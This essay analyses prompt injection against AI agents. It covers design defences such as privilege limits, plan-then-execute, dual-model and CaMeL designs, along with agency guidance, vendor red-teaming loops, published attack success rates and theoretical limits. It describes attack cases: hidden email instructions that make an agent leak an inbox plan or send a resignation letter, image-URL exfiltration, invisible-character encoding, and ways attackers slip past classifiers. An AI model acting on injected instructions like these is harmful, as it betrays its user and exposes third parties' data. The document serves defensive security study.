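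MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Proofs and official evaluations took years, so secure products were expensive and already old when they reached the market. Buyers chose newer, less secure products, and low sales made the secure ones even more expensive. Even government buyers did this. One person in the industry recalled that government tenders would imply strong security requirements, which officials then waived or watered down.

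The government eventually settled for C2, a class that most manufacturers could reach with their standard products. By the late 1990s it was clear that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. Most evaluated products were in the lower classes, so their record is weak evidence against the few systems built to the panel's design.

The controls also suited some kinds of work better than others. At the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon, people with Secret clearance shared a computer that held Top Secret data, and informal reports suggest the controls were useful there. But a system built on the same security model was almost unusable when the Naval Research Laboratory tried it for military email. An inbox mixes messages of different sensitivity, and people constantly copy material between them.

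### An agent with no more power than a stranger

Peters's advice about programs also applies to a language model that reads text from strangers. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm. They doubt that general-purpose agents can be made reliably safe with current language models. Instead, they propose limiting agents to certain tasks and enforcing those limits with software outside the model.

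One of their examples is an email assistant that can read its user's inbox and calendar and send messages. The user might ask it to summarize the status of a project, tell regular collaborators about a holiday, or answer an incoming email with information from other recent emails. Anyone can send this user an email with a hidden instruction. An attacker might want the assistant to leak a confidential plan, ask a colleague, in the user's name, to approve something, or delete a warning before the user sees it.

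The simplest hard limit follows from David C's description of a language model as a confusable deputy. While an agent is reading a text, it should have no more privileges than the person who wrote the text. A stranger can send the user an email but can't search the user's inbox, so the agent loses access to the inbox when it opens the stranger's email. If the email tells the agent to find a confidential plan in the inbox, the instruction fails, however persuasive it is. An agent that has read texts by several people keeps only the privileges that all of them have. It regains the others when it restarts with none of those texts in its memory.

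Under this rule the assistant can still summarize the project if ordinary software collects the emails first and the model can only show its summary to the user. It can announce the holiday if software picks out the regular collaborators by counting meetings, so that the model never reads the invitations. But it can't answer a stranger's question from the user's other emails, because it would have to read the stranger's words while it had access to the inbox.

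The Ware task force similarly proposed that a computer automatically adjust a running job's secrecy label according to the files the job opened. A document that draws on both secret and public files is secret, and by the same logic an agent that has read both trusted and untrusted text is untrusted.

Hard limits only work if the software around the model enforces them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies write that agents "should consider the trust level of data sources" when they make decisions. If the model makes that judgement, an injected instruction can corrupt it. The agencies' advice to check every request at a central point outside the agent is much stronger.

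### Three dangerous ingredients

A less strict rule is enough if the only concern is data theft. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so the designer can remove whichever one the user will miss least.

An email assistant that can't send anything can still search the whole inbox, summarize it and write drafts for the user to send. Its designers also have to stop it displaying images from the web, because an attacker could have it write an image address that contains stolen data. The user's computer would send that data to the attacker when it tried to load the image. Links carry a similar risk if the user clicks on them.

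Alternatively, the assistant could still send email but read only messages from colleagues. It could not help with customers' emails, and it would still be vulnerable if a colleague forwarded an attacker's text. Removing access to private data makes little sense here, since the assistant's job is to handle a private inbox. That restriction is much better suited to an agent that researches public web pages.

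Willison's rule does not cover sabotage. An assistant that can email only people inside the company can't send a plan to an outsider, but it can still send a colleague a false request for approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating internal email as safe.

### Deciding the steps before reading

Other designs let the assistant read untrusted text and act in the same task, but keep the text from influencing which actions it takes. In the pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call plan-then-execute, the assistant writes a fixed list of actions before it reads anything except the user's request. Suppose the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss. It plans to read today's calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. An attacker who has hidden an instruction in a calendar invitation can't add a step or change the address, because the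 assistant settled both before it opened the calendar. The attacker can still change what the email says.

Under this pattern, the assistant can still carry out all three of the user's requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the pattern to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' emails should rarely determine what the assistant does next. The plan needs some flexibility. For example, the plan for the holiday message has to be written before the assistant knows who the recipients are.

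The weak point is the reply to an incoming email. If the email comes from an attacker, the approved plan already includes searching the user's recent messages and writing back to the attacker. A hidden instruction can make the assistant look up something more sensitive and encode it in the reply in invisible characters, so a user who checks the reply before it goes out may see nothing wrong.

A second pattern, Willison's dual LLM, divides the work between two models. The privileged model makes the plan and uses the tools but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a label, and the privileged model works only with the label. For example, it can have the software email "answer 1" to a customer without reading it. The assistant again keeps most of its uses, but an attacker may still control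 what the quarantined model writes in the body of the email.

The protection is much better when the software accepts only very short answers from the model that reads the untrusted text. Suppose an agent has to collect this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no when asked whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file included, but could have done that anyway by sending a fake invoice.

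In CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), the agent writes a short computer program for the task instead of a list, and ordinary software runs it. To send the schedule, the program reads the calendar, has a model without tools format the entries, and emails the result to the boss. Because the agent finishes writing the program before the program reads the calendar, the entries can't change its steps, though they can still change the wording of the email.

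Unlike a simple list, a program can also include repetition and conditions, and it shows where each piece of data comes from and where it goes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that this could make human checks more efficient. For example, the software could interrupt the user only when text from a private file is about to go to an outside address.

All these designs are less useful when the right next step depends on what the agent has just read. An agent that answers questions from a company database normally looks at its first results and searches again if something is missing. If the database might contain injected text, the safe version can't look at the results, so it can't tell whether it has answered the question.

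A plan can also be too loose to protect anyone. An assistant that organizes files might commit to two harmless commands, one to find files and one to move them. An attacker who controls which files it finds and where it moves them can use these commands to put confidential files on a public drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analysed the designs only on paper, so their judgements don't show how often attacks would succeed in practice or how much work users would lose.

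### The advice of the Five Eyes agencies

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the other four countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance recommended limits on AI agents' tasks as well as their design. They said organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and, until standards mature, put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Organizations should also ask whether a simpler tool could do the job, or whether they could drop the task altogether.

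The agencies recommend giving deployed agents little access at first and adding more only as evaluations justify it. Each agent should have its own identity, the minimum access for its task, and credentials that expire when the task is done. It should not be able to alter its own logs. A person should approve any action where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting important records, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are. If the agent decided, an attacker could persuade it that no approval was necessary.

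Taken literally, the advice on tasks rules out most email assistants, because almost every working inbox contains something sensitive. The agencies don't seem to expect full compliance. They criticize an email assistant that can write to any inbox, but they don't object to email assistants altogether, and they acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Their detailed controls seem partly meant for organizations that already use agents for more than low-risk tasks.

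Human approval is also a weaker limit than it appears. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that people who approve many actions get tired and start approving unsafe ones. Checking an email is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder when the assistant reads it aloud through a phone or watch.

### Do the limits remove what people want?

The main objection to hard limits is that they take away much of what makes agents attractive. People want an agent that can handle a task whose steps they haven't worked out, and such an agent has to change course in response to what it reads. The Record reports that David C pointed to a proposed solution whose author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

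The military's experience supports the objection. Separation added about 40% to the cost of computing, and hardly anyone bought more secure systems when they became available. Companies may be just as reluctant to buy agents that can do less than a competitor's. Willison has filed 30 posts under the label "lethal trifecta". One of them is about ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July 2026 and he calls "very powerful".

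Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that companies have options between an agent that can do anything and no agent at all. Many companies need an agent for only a few known tasks, and the researchers' analysis of the email assistant suggests that a fixed plan would interfere with few of these. A customer-service agent could be limited further, so that it only chooses from a list of approved actions, such as finding the customer's last order, and never reads the results. In 1972, Anderson's panel similarly argued that the Air Force could safely share some computers among users with different clearances if those users could only run queries, not write programs.

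Separation should also be easier now. The Air Force had to buy another mainframe or spend time clearing the one it had. A company can start a fresh language model session in seconds, so it can have one agent read web pages and another handle private files, with only a narrow channel between them. New models need not make the protection obsolete. In a design such as CaMeL, the limits are in the software around the model, so a company can replace the model without rebuilding them. Digital's secure system, by contrast, was tied to hardware that aged during development. The company must still review the limits in a CaMeL-style design whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

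These replies are weakest for tasks that require the agent to combine a stranger's words with private data and then send something out. Many companies would want an agent to do this, for example to answer customers' emails using company records. A person can check each answer, but this takes time and the person may miss hidden data. Alternatively, software can restrict the agent to a few standard answers. A company that wants free-form answers without a person checking them has to accept that some attacks will succeed.

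## The case for deploying and managing the losses

Companies tolerate some crime. Shops lose stock to thieves and employees fall for fraudulent emails, yet few shops lock up all their stock and few firms stop their employees from using email. They spend money on prevention until the next measure would cost more than it saves, and cover the remaining losses. People who would give AI agents broad access today reason in much the same way.

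Organizations that take this approach accept that some attacks will succeed and weigh the expected loss when deciding whether to deploy. The expected loss is the number of tasks the agent performs, multiplied by the share of tasks in which it meets an attack, the share of those attacks that succeed, and the average cost of a successful attack. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 emails a year, one in a thousand contains a prompt injection, and 2% of the injections work. The company then suffers two successful attacks a year. If each costs $5,000 to put right, the company loses $10,000 a year, which may be far less than the agent's work is worth.

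Average cost is a good guide only when no single loss can ruin the company. The case for managing losses therefore needs evidence both that successful attacks are rare and that their damage is limited or reversible. AI vendors mostly publish evidence about how often attacks succeed.

### How OpenAI hardens its browser agent

In December 2025, the same month Gartner told its clients to block AI browsers, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI still kept the Atlas agent available. It wants to make attacks so difficult and costly that people can trust the agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", though such a colleague can still be fooled occasionally.

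OpenAI relies on repeatedly attacking its own Atlas agent and fixing the weaknesses it finds. It trained a language model to attack the agent using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and is rewarded for those that work. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.

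When this process finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore it and continue the user's task. It also adjusts the monitoring and safety instructions around the model. It then sends the new version to all Atlas users and continues the search. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can add that technique to the process too.

In one attack from the loop, an email planted in a user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation on the user's behalf.

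By July 2026 OpenAI had developed the attacking model into a stronger one, GPT-Red, which it describes in *GPT‑Red* (2026). OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and still finishing their original tasks, because a defender rewarded only for resisting could learn to refuse everything. In a copy of a public attack contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also took over a vending machine in OpenAI's office that an AI agent was running, cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

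OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One family of attacks had worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version. That is a large improvement, though an attack that works one time in twelve or fifteen would still be well worth trying.

The loop gives the vendor some advantages. OpenAI's attacking model has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders don't have, and one update protects every user at once. But OpenAI can train the agent only against attacks that someone has already found, and an outsider needs only one new attack to succeed.

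OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't need them, to check each confirmation request carefully, and to avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". This advice is sensible, but many people would want an agent to carry out instructions like that.

### How Anthropic came to let its agent act alone

Anthropic widened access to its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, in stages. When the pilot began in August 2025, the agent by default asked the user before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data (Willison, 2025). In November, Anthropic opened it to all Max plan subscribers, citing progress in an internal test that gave the attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with Anthropic's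 new safeguards. Anthropic wrote that even 1% was a "meaningful risk" and that "no browser agent is immune".

By August 2026 the agent was available on every paid plan and no longer needed approval for each action. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* attributes this to three improvements. Anthropic trains Claude on a growing library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and real use. Programs called probes scan each web page or email for likely injections before Claude acts on it, and warn Claude if they find one. A classifier then compares each action Claude is about to take with what the user asked for, and blocks any that don't match.

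Like a hard limit, the classifier works outside the agent, but it evaluates each action and can make mistakes. An attacker who disguises a theft as part of the user's request might get it past the classifier. Anthropic describes prompt injection as "a moving target" and does not call the problem solved.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic thinks an agent is useful only if it can act in the user's real accounts, and it expects some attacks to succeed. Anthropic puts more weight on measurement than OpenAI does. It gave the agent more freedom as measured attack rates fell, so its case depends on what those rates measure.

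### Payment cards, the best precedent

To pay with a card, a customer has to reveal its number. Every shop, waiter and website that receives the number could try to use it again or lose it to a thief, so it can't stay secret for long. Banks issued the cards anyway and built a system to contain the fraud.

The bank that issued a card compares each payment with the customer's usual spending before approving it. If someone pays with the card in Leeds at noon and in Lima an hour later, the bank can refuse the second payment or ask the customer to confirm it. Customers who find a false charge on their statement can dispute it, and the bank can then take the money back from the shop's bank, which is called a chargeback.

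Rules set in advance determine who pays for what the bank can't recover. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use of a credit card. The rest falls on banks and shops, which are better placed to prevent fraud. In 2015 the big American card networks began charging the cost of most counterfeit-card fraud to whichever bank or shop had not adopted chip technology, which gave shops a reason to buy new card readers.

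Card fraud has stayed small in proportion to spending. The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority put it at about 0.03% of the value of card payments in the first half of 2023. Chips helped by producing a new code for each payment, so a thief can't reuse a copied code. Criminals responded by moving to online purchases, where there is no chip to check.

When an agent buys things with a payment card, the customer can already dispute a purchase that an attacker caused. But a chargeback can't reverse other harms, such as the leak of a private email. Losses from agents may also be harder to predict than card fraud, which consists mostly of many small, separate thefts, so banks can predict the yearly total. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 warns that a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing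 a target. Thousands of companies that use the same model could suffer the same attack on the same day.

The 0.03% fraud rate is also not comparable to the attack success rates that AI vendors publish. The fraud rate is a share of all card spending, nearly all of which is legitimate, while an attack success rate is a share of attacks only. A bank knows how much fraud its customers suffer in a year, but a company that knows 2% of attacks on its agent succeed must also know how many attacks to expect before it can estimate how many will succeed.

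### What the attack rates count

In February 2026 Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 that varied widely with the setting. In a coding test, according to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

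Those last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. So they are probably the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked, not the share of all attempts that worked.

Anthropic reports both counts for Opus 5, released in July 2026. The table shows the model's results with extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before it acts. Each cell gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

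| Setting and attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use, 200 attempts | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser use, 10 attempts | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The coding and computer-use tests used probes as safeguards. The browser test added the classifier that checks actions, and the two together are the main reason the attack success rate was zero. They cut the rate for the much weaker Opus 4.8 to 0.08% of attempts, with one of 129 scenarios broken. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the zero holds only with these safeguards switched on.

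A more capable model is not necessarily harder to attack. Without safeguards, 29.7% of browser attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. A company could therefore make its agent easier to attack by upgrading the model.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, maintains a benchmark for comparing vendors. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a contest, chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The Decoder gives 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 20.0%. Anthropic, which published this comparison, tested its own models without added safeguards and its competitors' models as released to the public, so any unfairness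 in the set-up probably favoured the competitors.

OpenAI's own tests rank the same models in the opposite order from Gray Swan's benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against a version called Terra and 2.94% against one called Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Luna was by far the weakest of the three, with attacks succeeding 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts, so a buyer who saw only one of these tests could pick the wrong model.

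OpenAI has also published a figure of 0.05% for Sol, but this covers direct injections, in which the user types the attack. The danger for most companies comes from injections in other people's emails, files and web pages.

For the next generation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to these indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged over queries, so about one attack in 480 succeeded. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and drew the test attacks from GPT-Red, its own attacking model, so Astra may do worse against attackers that use different methods. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a lower figure for another model in the GPT-6 family, with about one attack in 35 succeeding.

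Vendors have differed in how much they disclose. In February 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but no rates by setting or for repeated attempts. Google's report on Gemini 3 claimed increased resistance without giving absolute rates.

Models also change faster than most companies can review them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The rates for earlier models don't apply to these versions, so a company needs results for the exact model and safeguards it plans to use.

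### Why 200 attempts did not guarantee success

If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have passed the reported 78.6% success rate after eight attempts and been almost certain to succeed after 200. The actual rate after 200 attempts was lower because some scenarios were more vulnerable than others.

If one of the ten houses on a street is unlocked, a burglar who picks a house at random and tries the door has a 10% chance of getting in. Trying the same door 200 times doesn't improve the odds, because a locked door stays locked.

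The results for Opus 5 show the same pattern. In the computer-use test without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded. If these successes had been spread at random, they would have fallen in about nine of the 14 scenarios, but they all fell in one. About 7.5% of attempts in that scenario worked, so someone with 30 attempts would have roughly a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed.

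This weakens the simple form of the argument that a persistent attacker always gets through, but it is little reassurance to companies because the average rate of 0.54% doesn't describe any of the 14 scenarios. A company faces a far greater risk than the average suggests if its daily work resembles the vulnerable scenario, and may face very little if its work resembles the others. It has to test the agent on its own tasks to find out which applies.

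### What a fixed set of tests can't show

A test with no successful attacks does not rule out risk. Anthropic chose the 129 browser scenarios, so they are not a random sample of what people do online. Even if they were, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence.

A bigger problem is that tests contain only attacks that someone has already invented. Opus 4.5 shows how much this matters. In November 2025, safeguards cut the success rate against it from 8.0% to 1.4%. Anthropic later retired that test because no attack in it worked on newer models any more, and wrote a harder one with attacks from professional testers. In the new test, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone 17.6% of the time, and the best safeguards of November 2025 reduced this only to 16.7%. The model was the same, but the safeguards hardly recognized the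 new attacks. (Anthropic also changed how it graded attacks and let the model think for longer, so the two tests are not strictly comparable.)

A company that deployed the agent in November 2025 because of the 1.4% figure was thus relying on a number that better attackers could have raised about twelvefold. Better attackers could also raise the 2026 figure above zero. Anthropic itself warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and researchers have broken many published defences by adapting their attacks to them.

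Anthropic tries to reduce the problem by testing with attackers that learn. In its coding test, though, the attacker had practised on earlier models before being used against Opus 5, so the results may make the newer model look more secure than it is. In the computer-use test, the attacker could practise on the test scenarios themselves.

Test results can also overstate the danger. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Its browser test includes only environments in which the agent is sure to see the attack, whereas in real use the agent may never open the malicious page. The tests also count every successful attack equally, regardless of how much harm it does. Anthropic says that 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5 with safeguards, all in low-severity scenarios.

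### The vendor's gain and other people's losses

Vendors have an interest in deployment because they earn money from every subscription. When an attacker tricks an agent into forwarding confidential letters, the vendor can use the incident as a training example, but the harm falls on the customer and on the people who wrote the letters. Those people may not know that the recipient uses an agent.

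Users are also badly placed to protect themselves. Willison called Anthropic's approach to its 2025 pilot the most open-eyed he had seen, but still thought it "doomed to failure" because he considered it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to judge these risks well. VentureBeat reports that he made the same complaint when Anthropic told users of another agent to watch for suspicious actions.

Defenders of deployment can reply that vendors lose customers if their agents become known for leaking secrets, so they have a strong reason to keep improving. Vendors' behaviour partly supports this. OpenAI used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest training runs of that type, and Anthropic has moved much of the checking of actions from the user to its own classifier. Keeping agents off the market would also deprive people of the work agents could have done for them.

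Reputation is a weak incentive when victims can't tell what happened. A customer whose data leaks through an agent may mistake it for an ordinary leak and never trace it to the email that contained the injected instructions. Card-issuing banks had a financial incentive as well, because once the law limited what cardholders could lose, the banks had their own money at stake in every fraud they failed to stop.

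An AI vendor could accept a similar obligation by contract and reimburse customers for losses from successful injections. To price that promise, it would need to know how often its agents are attacked in real use and how much the damage costs, which it can't learn from test results. A company considering an agent can ask the vendor which losses it would cover, and a refusal to cover any would be informative. But even full reimbursement of the customer would not help an outsider whose confidential letter was in the customer's inbox.

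## Is the flaw really unfixable?

Companies that refuse agents, confine them or budget for losses all assume that nobody can fix prompt injection. If somebody can, the limits and losses are temporary, and a company that refuses agents now may only need to wait for a better product. Experts usually support the assumption with an argument about how language models work, which is weaker than a proof. Fred Cohen's work on computer viruses shows that even a proof can leave many questions unanswered.

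### Cohen's proof

Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. The first one took eight hours to write in November 1983, and Cohen tested it with permission on a shared Unix computer. It gained every privilege on the system within an hour in each of five trials. The administrators then banned further security experiments.

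Cohen proved that no program that examines other programs for viruses can be right every time. For any detector D, an attacker can write a program C that runs D on C's own code and then does the opposite of what D reports, spreading if D reports it as clean and infecting nothing if D reports it as a virus.

A detector that watches what programs do, instead of reading their code, has the same problem. Cohen's example is a compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into software a computer can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by Cohen's definition, though a legitimate one. It acts as a virus only when given certain inputs, so the detector would have to recognize those inputs by their appearance, and the proof shows that no detector can do that perfectly.

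### What the proof leaves open

Program C defeats detector D, but a different detector could easily recognize C. Cohen showed that for any virus there is a detector that catches it, and for any detector there is a virus that evades it. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* he sums this up with an old western saying, "ain't a horse that can't be rode". His result describes the antivirus industry fairly well, since its products need constant updates but still catch a great many viruses.

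Since the proof rules out only a perfect detector, Cohen suggested that people might accept many false alarms, and even some missed viruses, to catch a large number of others.

A computer can also avoid having to tell viruses from harmless programs by running only programs on an approved list. This blocks C without examining it, but it also blocks every harmless program that nobody has approved yet. That matters little for a cash machine, which runs the same software for years, but it is a serious problem for a programmer who writes and runs new code all day.

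Cohen called isolation the only provably safe policy of the time, since a virus can't cross between users who share nothing, but he also called it "unacceptable if we wish to benefit from the work of others". Policies between free sharing and isolation tend to get stricter over time. Tracking exactly where information has gone takes too much computation, so a cautious system blocks a growing amount of harmless sharing.

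Even a list of approved programs can let a virus in because, as Cohen pointed out, there is no fundamental distinction between data and programs. An approved word processor, for example, may open a document and run a virus written as a macro.

### SQL injection, a flaw with a cure

SQL injection also comes from mixing data and instructions, but parameterized queries prevent it completely. The database interprets the command before adding the visitor's text, so the text can't change the command.

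The fix spread slowly. David C dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s, a decade or more before the attacks peaked, and writes that the flaw is now rare in websites. But as recently as 2023, criminals used SQL injection against the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from many organizations.

A flaw that is fixable in principle can still do damage for many years, because every developer has to apply the fix. For a company that depends on other people's software, whether suppliers have applied the fix matters as much as whether one exists.

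### Why language models seem to lack a cure

The usual argument about language models has four premises. One is that the model receives everything, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email, as a single stream of tokens. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a token normally gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or the stranger.

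Another premise is that nothing enforces a boundary within that stream. Developers put markers around untrusted text and label its source. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices that don't create a hard security boundary. The labels influence the model's output, but unlike a database, which can keep a visitor's text from running as a command, the model has no separate step that stops it from acting on the marked text.

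Models learn during training to prioritize some text over other text, so the argument also depends on this learned separation being unreliable. There is good evidence that it is. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer the speaker mainly from how a text sounds, not from its label.

The remaining premise is that attackers adapt and keep looking for wording the model has not learned to resist. If they always sent the same texts, an unreliable habit might still be good enough.

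Together, these premises support the conclusion that nobody can guarantee a current model will resist every injection. They don't establish how often attacks will succeed, or that every future model must work the same way. Researchers have challenged every premise except the last by changing the models, and have tested the last by attacking published defences.

### Marking data inside the model

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that gives every token two possible embeddings. The model uses the normal embedding for tokens in the instructions and a version rotated by 90 degrees for tokens in the data. Attackers can't change which embedding their text gets by typing something, because the surrounding software decides which text counts as data.

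Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, without training them specifically to resist attacks. ASIDE raised scores by 12 to 44 percentage points on a measure of how well a model follows instructions in the right place and ignores them in the wrong one, with little effect on general usefulness. In one set of text tasks with hidden instructions, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. In a harder set, it fell only from 45% to 36%, and it rose slightly for one model.

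These results count against the premise that everything must share one undifferentiated stream. A simple classifier could tell instructions from data with perfect accuracy as soon as one of the ASIDE models began processing them. But nothing forced the model to use that distinction, and it still followed some of the injected instructions.

The tests also involved only single exchanges, in which it was clear in advance which text was data. An agent works through many steps, and its user may want it to follow instructions it finds along the way, such as directions in a colleague's email.

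StruQ, an earlier design, also separates instructions from data. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) explains that StruQ gives each its own channel but relies on a specially trained model to follow only the instruction channel. The boundary is therefore still learned. Work on the models' internals continues, and *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that a model becomes more robust with learned gates on its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the text influence one another.

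Training agents on more injection attacks can make them easier to hijack, according to research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). A large collection of attacks may repeat the same attack many times. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their agents on attacks that their own automated attackers find, so their customers should ask how varied those attacks are as well as how numerous.

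### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that attackers adapt. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but usually against fixed sets of known attacks or weak automated ones.

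Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using several automated methods and an online contest with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded in over 90% of test cases against most of the defences, and in every case tried against StruQ. People did better than software on a selected group of scenarios, where an automated search succeeded in 69% and the contest participants together succeeded in all.

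This is strong evidence against trusting a low attack success rate from a fixed test, including some of the rates that vendors publish. It is weaker evidence about what happens to an ordinary company, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in some tests the attackers could see a filter's suspicion score for each attempt. Someone who emails an injection to a stranger's agent usually gets much less feedback.

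The 12 defences also all used better prompts, extra training or some form of detection to stop the model from following an injected instruction, or to notice when it did. CaMeL and similar designs instead limit in advance which tools an agent can use. None of the 12 did this, so their failure does not show that hard limits fail.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors, which are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks, as a limited part of a wider defence. They also point out that no test can prove a defence robust, because testers can only try hard to break it and fail.

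### What the new proofs rule out

Several researchers have tried to replace the argument from design with a theorem. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Dewank Pant, Shruti Lohani and Avijit Kumar start with how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

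error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two groups of representations are. It is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best method makes a mistake 1% of the time. Only a TV of 1 brings the error down to zero.

The groups clearly overlap for single words, since "the" has the same embedding in any text. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the groups also overlap for words in context. The ASIDE results make that assumption doubtful for some new designs, though they also show that a model can contain the right information about a text's source and still follow instructions in the text.

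The theorem's definition of security is also narrower than it sounds. It requires a model's decisions, such as whether to use a tool, to depend on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. Pant and colleagues argue that training on a finite number of examples can't guarantee this for endless possible encodings. But a model that obeyed every hidden command, in any encoding, would satisfy the definition. The theorem therefore rules out one kind of consistency, which is not quite the same as proving that some injection will always work.

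*The Defense Trilemma*, by Manish Bhatt and colleagues, concerns wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe if the score is below some limit. Suppose a wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and always treats similar prompts similarly. Suppose also that a series of safe prompts gets closer and closer to a prompt whose score is exactly at the limit. The wrapper changes none of the safe prompts, so it can't change the one they approach either. That prompt is not safe, but it reaches the model unaltered.

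Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof by computer. The proof alone shows only that a borderline prompt gets through. Showing that clearly unsafe prompts also get through requires further assumptions about how quickly danger increases. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that simply blocks suspicious messages, because such a filter switches suddenly from allowing messages to blocking them. It will block some harmless messages, much as an approved list refuses harmless programs.

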